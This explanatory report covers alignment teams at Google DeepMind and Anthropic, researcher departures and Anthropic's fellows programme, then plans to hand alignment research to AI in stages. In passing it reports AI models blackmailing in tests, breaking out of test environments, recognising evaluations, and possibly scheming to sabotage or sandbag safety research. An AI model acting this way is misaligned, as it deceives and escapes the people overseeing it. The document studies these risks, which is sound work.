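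Google was reorganising some of its other safety staff at the same time. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that a responsibility team of about 90 people was to leave DeepMind for the company's global affairs organisation in early September, bringing it closer to lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they feared losing access. The team was separate from ASAT and much larger than the 2024 estimates of ASAT's size.

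ASAT also lost staff. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who both worked on AGI safety at the lab, announced in September that they had resigned. Two people would be 4% to 7% of the team, based on the 2024 figures. Chughtai said that AI capabilities were advancing faster than alignment and called on companies to slow down. He planned to help more people work on reducing catastrophic risks.

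Neither seems to have left because of a dispute with the team. Engels said he had enjoyed the work but thought the stakes were now too high to stay. He turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR to study how misalignment arises during training and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

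## Anthropic's alignment teams and the dispute over joining them

Many of the alignment researchers who left OpenAI and Google DeepMind went to Anthropic. The company splits its alignment work among several teams, and since early 2025 it has trained more than 200 people through a fellowship that also serves as a long job trial. Anthropic employs so many people who fear AI that it has become the centre of an argument over whether such people should work at a frontier lab. In September 2026 one of its researchers resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and several colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed his concerns.

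### How the teams divide the work

The Interpretability team tries to reverse engineer trained models, work that Anthropic calls one of its core research bets on safety. Co-founder Chris Olah leads this research, according to Contrary Research. The Frontier Red Team tests the models' capabilities and tries to anticipate future ones. Alignment Science studies how models can go wrong and how to keep later ones honest and harmless. It often works with the other two teams.

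Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the month he resigned from OpenAI. His new team was to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, much the same agenda as Superalignment's. Anthropic researchers working on related problems had already trained "sleeper agents", models that kept a planted bad behaviour through safety training, and had experimented with debate. Leike was still running an alignment team in January 2026. Evan Hubinger also leads alignment research at the company, and it's hard to tell from outside how the two divide the work.

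Anthropic's job advertisement for Alignment Science now lists seven topics. Two come from Leike's original three, and others include AI control, stress-testing with deliberately flawed models, and alignment assessments. In an assessment, researchers examine a new Claude model before release, document its most worrying tendencies and present the evidence on how much risk its misalignment poses. A team known for long-term questions therefore regularly takes part in product launches. Some of the topics predate Leike's arrival, so the longer list doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic added people for each one.

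A researcher there might train a model to get around one of Anthropic's own safety techniques. More modest projects include building a tool to check whether AI-written jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) work, or writing scripts that produce test questions in bulk. Anthropic wants people who prefer fast, collaborative projects to long solo ones. It offers a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000 plus equity, and will match some of the equity that employees donate.

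Some of the research is also meant to persuade people outside the company. A member of the alignment science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the blackmail test was meant to produce results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". The test later helped Anthropic find a gap in its training as well. But a scenario chosen for its effect on an audience is a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

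Anthropic has not published a headcount for any of these teams, though it says it is growing Interpretability. The closest figure to a total is still the outside estimate of 40 full-time technical safety staff in 2025. At least one senior researcher has left since then. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to The State of AI's coverage of the September resignation.

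### Growing through fellowships

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would work full-time with its researchers for six months from March 2025, without becoming employees. In the previous year, its staff had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, many of them published at leading conferences, and the company wanted more people to be able to enter the field. By autumn 2026, more than 200 fellows had taken part, and the standard term was four months.

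Applicants for Anthropic's 2026 cohorts provided references and went through technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Constellation, which runs the Berkeley workspace where many fellows sit, managed the applications. Fellows must be fluent in Python, but they don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. They must also already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada. Anthropic sponsors visas for employees but not for fellows, so some people whom the company could hire directly can't join the programme.

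Mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. The mentors for 2026 included Leike and Collin Burns, who worked together on Superalignment. A fellow received $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. Over four months, that comes to roughly $65,000 in pay and $60,000 for compute. The total of about $125,000 is not much more than an alignment researcher's base salary for the same period, excluding the researcher's equity and compute.

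Two hundred fellows working four months each provide about 67 person-years of research. That averages roughly 40 people at any one time over the 19 months to October 2026, about equal to the outside estimate of Anthropic's entire technical safety staff. The comparison overstates the programme's contribution, because many fellows are new to the field and every fellow takes up a mentor's time. Still, few other methods could have added so many hours of alignment research so quickly.

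Some of the results are well known. In a study of subliminal learning, fellows and their mentors had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on the numbers, and it developed the same preference. Misaligned traits spread in the same way, even when the data was heavily filtered, but only if both models had started from the same base model. This is a practical worry for any lab that trains models on the output of earlier ones. Fellows also ran the blackmail scenario and similar tests on 16 leading models, and models from several companies misbehaved.

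Other projects were closer to security. One fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made the method a key part of the safeguards it requires for its more dangerous models. A group of fellows contributed a new type of sparse autoencoder to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection that the Interpretability team asks readers to treat like early results shared at a lab meeting. More recent fellows have also tested AI agents as alignment researchers.

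Anthropic reported in autumn 2026 that over 65% of fellows had published work from the programme and that over 35% of those in past cohorts had joined the company full-time to work on safety. That would mean at least 70 hires if all 200 fellows had finished, but the true number could be lower because some may still have been in the programme. Earlier advertisements gave higher figures, with over 80% producing papers and over 40% receiving job offers. The difference probably doesn't reflect a decline. According to a University of Chicago notice, the 80% figure came from a single cohort. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish, and some people turn down job offers.

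The fellowship has a clear advantage over interviews as a way of hiring, because Anthropic sees four months of someone's research before deciding. It also lets the company try people whose CVs would never get them an interview. But the number of fellows is becoming a less useful measure of alignment capacity. According to USC Viterbi, the tracks for January 2027 include reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems, as well as safety and security. Work on the first two can help align a model, but it can just as easily make one more capable or cheaper to run.

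### Hires from rival labs

Anthropic has also recruited experienced people from its competitors. Fortune (2024) judged it the main beneficiary of researchers' worries about safety elsewhere, since it had presented itself as more careful than OpenAI. Engineers who build models may also avoid a company they consider reckless, so a good reputation on safety also helps a lab hire the engineers it needs to compete with other labs.

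Andrea Vallone's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026 shows how hard it is to count what such hires add. She spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year there, she led research on how a chatbot should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress. OpenAI counts model policy separately from alignment, but at Anthropic Vallone works on the alignment team, under Leike. A count of alignment researchers across the two companies would have risen by one when she moved, even if she kept doing the same work.

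A move like this can still help the field if the new employer gives the researcher more compute or freedom, as Leike presumably hoped in 2024. Otherwise it strengthens one lab and weakens another, and the number of people working on the problem stays the same.

### Joining with reservations

Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for almost seven years, and wrote there about scheming and the risk of AI systems seeking power. In November 2025 he went to Anthropic to help design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) defends this decision but concedes an unusual amount to people who think it is wrong.

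The job suited his background, and he wanted to see firsthand the pressures he had been describing from a distance. He thought the work was worth trying, though he conceded that it might miss the main danger. If AI systems cause a catastrophe, he thought, it will probably be by disobeying their instructions, and well-written instructions won't prevent that.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study frontier models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour and support regulation in ways an outsider can't. But he is less sure of this than he would like, and he doesn't think the company's overall effect settles whether someone should join. He thinks a person can do useful safety research inside a company whose overall effect is bad, and he believes he knows people who are doing so.

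Carlsmith sees a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future. He thinks no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser and better-coordinated world would not let any of them try. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else will do it anyway. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

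He took several of the personal objections seriously. One was that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the field's talent, and he accepted that he would add to the problem. To protect his freedom to write, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for what he published about his own work there. He would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. He decided to accept equity for the time being, but admitted that it gave him a financial interest in decisions that should be based on safety. An evaluator whose findings could delay a model has the same conflict, and any employee who wants to keep a salary and colleagues has a weaker one.

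### Leaving, and staying in agreement

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure around it, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he did not call it fake. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and he was leaving the industry.

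The timing helped the message spread. Both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, as PBS noted, and Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public. Coxon had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, because he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. That answers a sceptic who might suspect a publicity stunt, since claims about terrifyingly powerful AI can make the company that builds it look valuable. By the time Coxon explained his equity position to Axios the next day, his announcement had more than 115 million views.

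Hubinger replied, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Hubinger, who heads much of Anthropic's research meant to prevent such a catastrophe, agreed with Coxon about how serious it was, but they disagreed about what a person who believes this should do.

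Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, had already left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, one of the organisations that now assess OpenAI from inside. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes colleagues who are terrified by what they are building but feel trapped. They believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. Benton wants the companies to hold AI progress to something like its present pace. He doubts that governments will find the will to arrange this while only employees can see how fast AI is progressing, and he thinks an independent evaluator can help make that pace visible to others.

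On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, went further and asked researchers to quit in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He admits that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and says he isn't judging those who stay. But he thinks safety work at the labs is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He says he dismissed warnings about AI for years because believing them would have meant that his life's work could do harm, and he suspects that others are doing the same.

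Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero makes him a recruiter as well as a critic. It also strengthens his case, because researchers who leave for LawZero can still work on making AI safe.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave the main reply to calls like Bengio's. He thinks many of the people building AI don't believe in the risks and don't want to slow down, contrary to the usual picture of a race in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. If Anthropic dropped out, these people would be pleased to have one less competitor and would find it easier to hire. By staying, a careful company can develop safety measures cheap enough for the others to copy.

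Bengio says no company is ready to build AI safely, so he rejects the argument that each must build it before its rivals. He may well be right about their readiness, but that doesn't answer Karnofsky, who was discussing what rivals would do if a whole company stopped. A single researcher who leaves, however, doesn't remove Anthropic from the race, and could be replaced by someone less careful or not replaced at all.

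### Influence over decisions

Employees have changed some of the labs' decisions. Curi reports that OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California, under pressure from its researchers and others. Anthropic's researchers complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep their best scientists.

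It is harder to know how much of this the staff caused, since executives were also reacting to a political backlash against AI. Many of the scientists a company most fears losing work on making models more capable, so an alignment researcher may have less leverage. Executives can safely ignore an employee who is certain to stay, so occasional resignations probably make the remaining employees' complaints more effective.

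Alignment staff have a better record on how Anthropic builds and protects its models. The advice data that reduced blackmail went into Claude's training, and the jailbreak method went into its safeguards. Neither change required the company to slow down or give up much money. Carlsmith is wary of any case for joining that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost, and these examples don't show that it would.

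Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents for Anthropic's share offering as showing that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. He also thinks they play down the risk of extinction. A prospectus may understate what the company would do for safety because it has to reassure investors, but investors can also hold the company to what the prospectus says.

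Employees have a small formal role in governing Anthropic. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they receive shares that carry votes only on certain matters, while the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. An independent trust elects most of the board, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. So the founders would need employees' support to override the trust on at least some questions. Employees cannot, however, stop a training run or a release.

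### What access adds to research

The Fellows Program is a useful test of the claim that safety researchers need to be inside a lab. Fellows have helped produce some of Anthropic's best-known alignment findings, mostly using open models and public interfaces that anyone can get. The work on subliminal learning, for example, didn't require a secret model. The program does give fellows a mentor who knows which questions matter to the lab, money for compute, and a way to get good results into the product. An outside funder could supply the compute and perhaps the mentor, but couldn't get results into the product.

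Some work does need inside access, such as assessing a model that is still in training, and at METR Benton will still depend on what the labs agree to show. Carlsmith's work on Claude's constitution would also make little sense outside the company that trains Claude. Access is therefore a strong reason to join a lab for particular jobs, but a fairly weak one for alignment research in general. This suggests that some people at Anthropic could do their current work elsewhere without losing much.

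### Lending credibility to the race

Critics also argue that respected safety researchers make a dangerous company look responsible. Fortune observed that a reputation for safety attracts engineers, who then make the models more capable, which gives the argument some support. Carlsmith worried that his move would signal more approval than he felt, and wrote the essay partly to correct that. But far more people will learn that he works at Anthropic than will read his reservations.

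Hubinger's reply to Coxon had the opposite effect. He said that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence, which does not make the company look safe and, given his position, is hard to dismiss as an uninformed outsider's opinion. Staff who speak this openly may do more to undermine a false sense of security than to create one, if they keep doing so once they have equity in a public company and the company lets them.

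Coxon thought silence was the more common outcome. He told Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at work. People had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could, even if they thought there was a decent chance of it all going wrong. Coxon worked on pretraining, where it is hard to argue that doing the job well makes the world safer. Alignment researchers have a better argument for staying, but the same focus on their own part could keep them in their jobs long after the reasons Carlsmith gave for joining had stopped being true.

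## The plan to hand alignment research to AI in stages

Hiring and fellowships add alignment researchers slowly, because each researcher takes months to find and train. OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked to AI systems to do much more of the work. In a staged handover, a lab gives AI a larger share of its alignment research each time the lab judges a new generation of models trustworthy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), call this a leading proposal for aligning a superintelligence, though they think it could fail catastrophically.

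Much of the reasoning comes from three people. Jan Leike proposed the plan in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI, and it became the basis of Superalignment the next year. In 2025, before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith examined how the plan could fail. That same year, Josh Clymer, a safety researcher, asked when a developer could responsibly let AI systems take over from people altogether.

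### A smaller target than superintelligence

Leike proposed a minimum viable product for alignment, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning the systems that come after it. Software companies often begin with such a product, the simplest version that is good enough to use. Leike's system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts or tell people everything it knew, as long as it was often helpful. People would only have to do the alignment research up to that point by themselves.

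One of Leike's main reasons for handing alignment research to AI was the shortage of researchers. He thought the field had many more promising ideas than people to pursue them. Once a model can do the work, a lab can run a thousand copies of it for the price of the computing power, which is much faster than training a thousand more experts.

The other attraction is speed. If AI makes capabilities research much faster while alignment still depends on a few hundred people, those people will probably run out of time. Shah and colleagues consider such a runaway acceleration plausible. They say AI may have to take on more safety research so that people can still notice problems and react, though their plan for Google DeepMind isn't mainly about automating that research.

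In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith adds an argument from difficulty. A safe superintelligence could itself do alignment research, so building a safe AI researcher can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence alone, they could build the AI researcher first and then have its help with the rest. This is worthwhile only if the AI researcher is a good deal easier to build than the superintelligence, since otherwise the extra step may not save time. Carlsmith thinks it is, but accepts that people can dispute this.

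The plan assumes that people can recognise good research when an AI produces it. Leike thinks they usually can, because judging an idea is easier than having it. A researcher could ask a model for a hundred proposals, or a million, and keep the best. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) gives the example of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet two committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept 77% of them.

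That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the two committees would have agreed 62.5% of the time if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike concedes that work designed to fool a reviewer may be much harder to judge, and that rewriting a suspicious program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it without running it.

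Leike's better argument is that if nobody can recognise good alignment research, the field is in trouble with or without AI, because a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else.

### The stages

The authors divide the process differently, but a lab that followed the plan would go through roughly four stages:

1. Agents do well-specified empirical work. In a project like Anthropic's on blackmail, people would choose which explanations to compare, and agents would write the training examples, train the small models and score the results.
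2. People spend more of their time checking research and less of it doing research. OpenAI already expected this in 2022. Agents begin to propose hypotheses and design experiments as well.
3. Each generation of agents helps people assess the next. The agents gather evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and the lab relies on it when deciding how much work to give the new model.
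4. People delegate the direction of the research too, including the choice of problems. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues describe, this happens once agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task.

Carlsmith would start with experiments because people have a good record of judging them. Some alignment research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which a reviewer can ask whether the data fit the hypothesis and then run another test. But some of it is closer to philosophy, such as working out how a system nobody has built might go wrong, or deciding what a complete safety argument should contain. People can do little about such questions except think and argue, and they often still disagree.

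An AI that is good only at experiments could still help with this conceptual work by testing ways to check it. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Researchers could then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well by themselves, reach the same results with the model's help. If they do, the method they used deserves more trust on questions whose answers nobody knows. This test requires accepted results to compare against, which new arguments about superintelligence lack. For subjects without such results, Carlsmith proposes narrower tests, such as planting mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether people find them with AI assistance.

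The third stage works only if successive generations of models are fairly similar. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities won't jump far ahead without a large increase in computing power or research effort, which would let developers find their mistaken assumptions as they go. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that most of its lessons might be useless after a major discontinuity. The Superalignment team's mixed results with chains of models showed that even small steps don't guarantee success.

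### What has to be true first

Leike's version depends on people checking the work. He wants researchers to mistrust the system and throw away anything they can't rigorously evaluate. A lab also has to show that each new model is sufficiently aligned, not just that it seems unchanged from the last one. Leike wants closer scrutiny of AI-written alignment research than of ordinary research because its results will shape the next generation of AI, which could give a misaligned system a route to power.

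Carlsmith asks for more ability. His AI researcher must perform all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, and do it safely. He names three conditions:

- People can evaluate the research well enough, including the parts they can't test.
- The systems aren't scheming (covertly pursuing an aim of their own), or people can get good work out of them safely even if they are.
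- The lab provides enough time, data, computing power and staff.

Carlsmith considers the practical failures covered by the last condition extremely serious. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Making a model good at any particular job also takes a lot of tedious effort, which a lab may prefer to put into a product.

Carlsmith thinks people could keep supervising such a system even if it became much better than they were. He uses "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research.

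He also thinks that evaluating work means judging who produced it as well as checking the work itself. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. Similarly, reviewers of scientific papers normally assume that the researchers were trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to assume this about an AI. The harder its work is to check, the more they need to know about the AI, such as how it behaves on problems they *can* check and what interpretability tools reveal about its aims.

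Clymer's analysis starts where Leike's ends, at the point when people can no longer check enough of the work for their oversight to matter. He sets two conditions for letting AI continue without them. The agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the task requires, and more trustworthy, meaning that they are about as safe as they appear and will stay that way until the task is done.

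The capability condition is fairly easy to test. A developer can interview the agents, watch them work for several months, and give them research problems whose solutions it has removed from their training data. If a model that has never seen the safety research of 2024 rediscovers much of it faster than people did, that is good evidence of ability.

Clymer expects trust to be harder to establish. The most direct evidence would be that the agents behave well in tests resembling the real task and aren't faking good behavior. He would add safeguards that work even if some agents are misaligned, and perhaps rewards that give agents a reason to cooperate. A developer could also ask agents to research, under human supervision, whether to hand over the work. If the agents had done the equivalent of several years of careful work on that question, more human effort might add little. He accepts that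 safeguards run entirely by AI would be brittle, and would use them only as an extra layer.

These conditions set a relative standard. Clymer compares AI agents with the human staff who would otherwise do the work, and points out that people also leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention. This standard is reasonable for a lab that is going ahead anyway, but agents could be safer than its staff and still not safe enough to build a superintelligence, in which case the lab should stop. Carlsmith leaves that option open, and says slowing capabilities down would remain extremely important even if the automation of alignment research succeeded.

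### How human judgement limits the speed-up

Suppose that 80% of alignment research is work that agents can do ten times faster than people, and 20% is judgement that only people can supply. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 28, with 20 days of human judgement and 8 days of agent work, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents finished instantly, the 20 days of judgement would remain, so the project could never go more than 5 times faster.

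The percentages are invented for illustration, but the same calculation shows what a lab would gain by changing them:

| Share of the work done by agents | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times | 100 times |

In the first row, making the agents another ten times faster achieves very little. Reducing the human share from 20% to 5% achieves much more, and the gain grows as the agents get faster. A lab in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to cut back human judgement, whether or not the agents are trustworthy enough.

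The calculation assumes that every project has to wait for human judgement. Carlsmith suggests that people could instead watch the research as it proceeds and step in only when they see a problem. That would remove most of the delay, but it would let the agents build on results that nobody had checked yet, so people would have to spot a serious mistake before it did damage.

Clymer gives an example of how little human review each task could get. If agents completed 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours, a lab with 40 people reviewing the results for eight hours a day would have just under two minutes per task. Someone might still have to press a button to approve the work, but in practice the lab would have handed over the research without ever deciding to.

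*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by counting words. Ten thousand agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could get through about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that. The ratio exaggerates the problem, because nobody needs to read every word a colleague writes, but people would have to rely on summaries written by other AI systems. Lermen also expects reviewers to become complacent after the first few batches of work turn out to be fine, as people do with other kinds of automation.

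### Whether a useful researcher is already dangerous

In 2022, OpenAI acknowledged a risk in its own plan, which is that the least capable model that can really help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use without solving alignment first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the labs, argues that an AI working on alignment has to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, which is nearly the same knowledge it would need to escape human control.

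Leike originally replied that the researcher could be a limited system. It wouldn't need internet access, lasting memory, long-term goals of its own or the ability to run arbitrary code. He admitted that these restrictions wouldn't stop a very intelligent system from breaking out if it tried, but thought they would add a margin of safety for a while.

This reply is less convincing now than when it was made. An agent that does empirical alignment research has to run code and train models, often over long periods. Labs use general-purpose models for this, and these learned about psychology and computer security from the same text as every other model. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that the labs already have models that are both useful and able to cause real harm.

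Carlsmith's more durable answer is that an agent running one experiment doesn't need to share the alignment field's long-term goal. A lab can divide the research into limited tasks and give each agent only the access its task requires. He thinks using the labs' models for alignment adds fairly little risk because they have already read about the dangerous subjects.

The objection is therefore much weaker against the first stage than against the last. Breaking into a company is serious, but it is a long way from resisting every attempt to shut the system down, and a lab can learn a good deal from agents whose abilities fall between the two. Directing a whole research programme is different because it requires long-term planning and a broad view of the situation, which are the abilities Leike hoped to leave out.

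### Faster capabilities research

Alignment research involves much the same daily work as research that makes models more capable, so an agent that can write training code and analyse experiments for one can do the same for the other. Leike saw this as one of the main drawbacks of the plan, but argued that AI would probably automate machine learning research anyway, in which case using it for alignment too wouldn't change the overall pace.

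That is a good reply to anyone who thinks alignment researchers would be to blame for the acceleration. Carlsmith makes a similar point, that their contribution is small compared with the enormous sums already going into capabilities. But neither reply shows that alignment would keep up. Suppose AI makes capabilities research five times faster and alignment research three times faster. After one year, capabilities have advanced by five years at the old pace and alignment by three, so alignment is two years further behind even though the alignment team has made more progress than in any previous year.

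Lermen gives reasons to expect such a gap. Capabilities researchers have clear scores that an AI can work to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% in early 2026. A model can't easily fake a working program, but it might appear honest in a test without being honest elsewhere. Researchers also don't fully agree on what some of the desired properties mean.

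Carlsmith notes that labs also need AI that does reliable work in biology or business strategy, where results are hard to score, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems. He adds that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. But he acknowledges that when an automated capabilities researcher makes a mistake and a training run fails, the lab can try again, while a mistake in the safety case for a dangerous model might leave no second chance. The solutions developed for biology could also come too late if labs automate AI research first.

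The balance also depends on how a lab uses its agents. It could reserve a large share of them for alignment, or wait to train the next model until alignment has caught up. But a lab whose agents double the speed of its alignment research can always argue for building a stronger model because it would do even better. A general promise of resources, like OpenAI's 20% pledge, wouldn't prevent this. Of the three objections, this one seems the hardest to answer with better research, because even an excellent automated alignment researcher helps only if the lab gives it enough time and compute.

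### Sabotage by a scheming system

A scheming system might do alignment research badly on purpose, or hold back good ideas while appearing to do its best, because successful research could lead people to discover or change its aims. Carlsmith notes that the good record of human science is less reassuring here. Physicists and biologists are used to catching honest mistakes and occasional fraud, but have rarely faced large numbers of capable colleagues who wanted the field to fail.

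His first reply is that the systems might not scheme at all. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming, and he expected the first AI researchers, if they arrived soon, to resemble those models. The evidence has since become harder to interpret. Lermen cites Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model openly mentioned being tested in about 1% of cases, while probes of its internal activity showed signs that it recognised the test in about 29%. Recognising a test, though not itself scheming, weakens the evidence from good behaviour in tests, which Clymer's trust condition relies on heavily.

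The next possibility is to detect scheming and train it away, with AI doing much of the research. Lermen objects that this is circular, because people would need a trustworthy AI to help them find out which AIs to trust. But people can check early experiments themselves and use the results to decide how much to trust the next system, so the process isn't entirely circular. Clymer hopes that errors won't build up from one generation to the next. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push. If each generation differs only slightly from the last, its agents might notice and correct whatever has gone wrong. He says he doesn't know whether AI systems behave like this, and a lab would need to find out before relying on a long chain of them.

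If a lab can't rule out scheming, it could still try to get useful work from the systems under tight restrictions. Carlsmith finds this frightening and says the first response should be to look for another plan, such as slowing down. If a lab did it anyway, he would prefer to limit the systems to research that people can check thoroughly, and to use the results as soon as possible to build systems that don't scheme. Even systems that don't scheme could make mistakes that nobody notices, and Bowkis and colleagues think this could be enough to make the plan fail.

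## The argument that delegated research could mislead its users

In May 2026 Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argued in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that the staged handover could fail even if the AI systems doing the research are not scheming. They conclude that such systems could still produce safety assessments that are convincing but catastrophically wrong. A lab could then deploy a misaligned AI while believing it to be safe. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is.

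Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on a lab that fails to align its next model but thinks it has succeeded. They set aside sabotage and the case of a lab that can't find a way to align the model but at least knows it has failed.

### How each model helps to assess the next

The paper treats AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1. Their work leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, given all the evidence. If that probability is high enough, the lab deploys Agent N+1, and copies of it help to assess Agent N+2. The plan needs an Agent 0 that isn't scheming and only a small increase in capability from each agent to the next.

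An overall safety assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement after reading the results. It justifies deployment only if it shows low risk and is calibrated, meaning that claims it gives a 90% chance are true about 90% of the time. A calibrated assessment that shows high risk is still useful, because the lab then knows to stop. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research too, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

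Labs are roughly at the first stage of the handover. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already help develop their successors. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the later stages agents will also invent the methods and the measures of success, while people act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

### Tasks that people judge badly

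In November 2024, Leike distinguished crisp from fuzzy tasks in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and experts may reasonably disagree.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because asking more people the same question won't fix a mistake that most of them make.

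| Kind of task | Can people judge the result? | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Yes, with a test that experts accept | Writing the code that runs a blackmail scenario |
| Fuzzy, easy to supervise | Usually, though they can't state an exact rule | Reading a transcript to see whether the model threatened anyone |
| Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Not reliably | Deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether Agent N+1 is scheming |

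Capabilities researchers have fewer tasks that are hard to supervise, because benchmarks score much of what they want to improve. Alignment researchers can't put a possibly dangerous model in a position to cause serious harm and wait to see what it does. They measure substitutes, such as answers on honesty tests, signals in a model's internal activity or the behaviour of weaker models, and then judge what these imply about how the model would act in that position. Combining many such results into one estimate and choosing what to research next are also hard to supervise. Leike made a similar concession in an April 2026 post when explaining why Anthropic had assigned its research agents to scalable oversight, writing that most alignment research "is not very crisp" (Leike, 2026).

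Research that looks clear-cut can also require a lot of judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test setting, how to interpret an odd transcript and what to put in the report. A lab that delegates this work therefore delegates some of the decisions that determine what the experiments can find. This weakens Carlsmith's case for delegating empirical research first, which relies on its resemblance to ordinary science.

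### Wrong results and wrong totals

A single wrong result can make a safety assessment wrong. For example, an agent might report that a training method makes models honest when it has only taught them to pass honesty tests. If nobody notices, later projects will build on the mistake. A flawed measure can do even more damage. People invented the performance gap recovered (PGR) score used in the weak-to-strong experiments, and agents have since worked to raise it. Once agents propose their own measures, a hidden flaw in one will affect every project that tries to improve its score on that measure.

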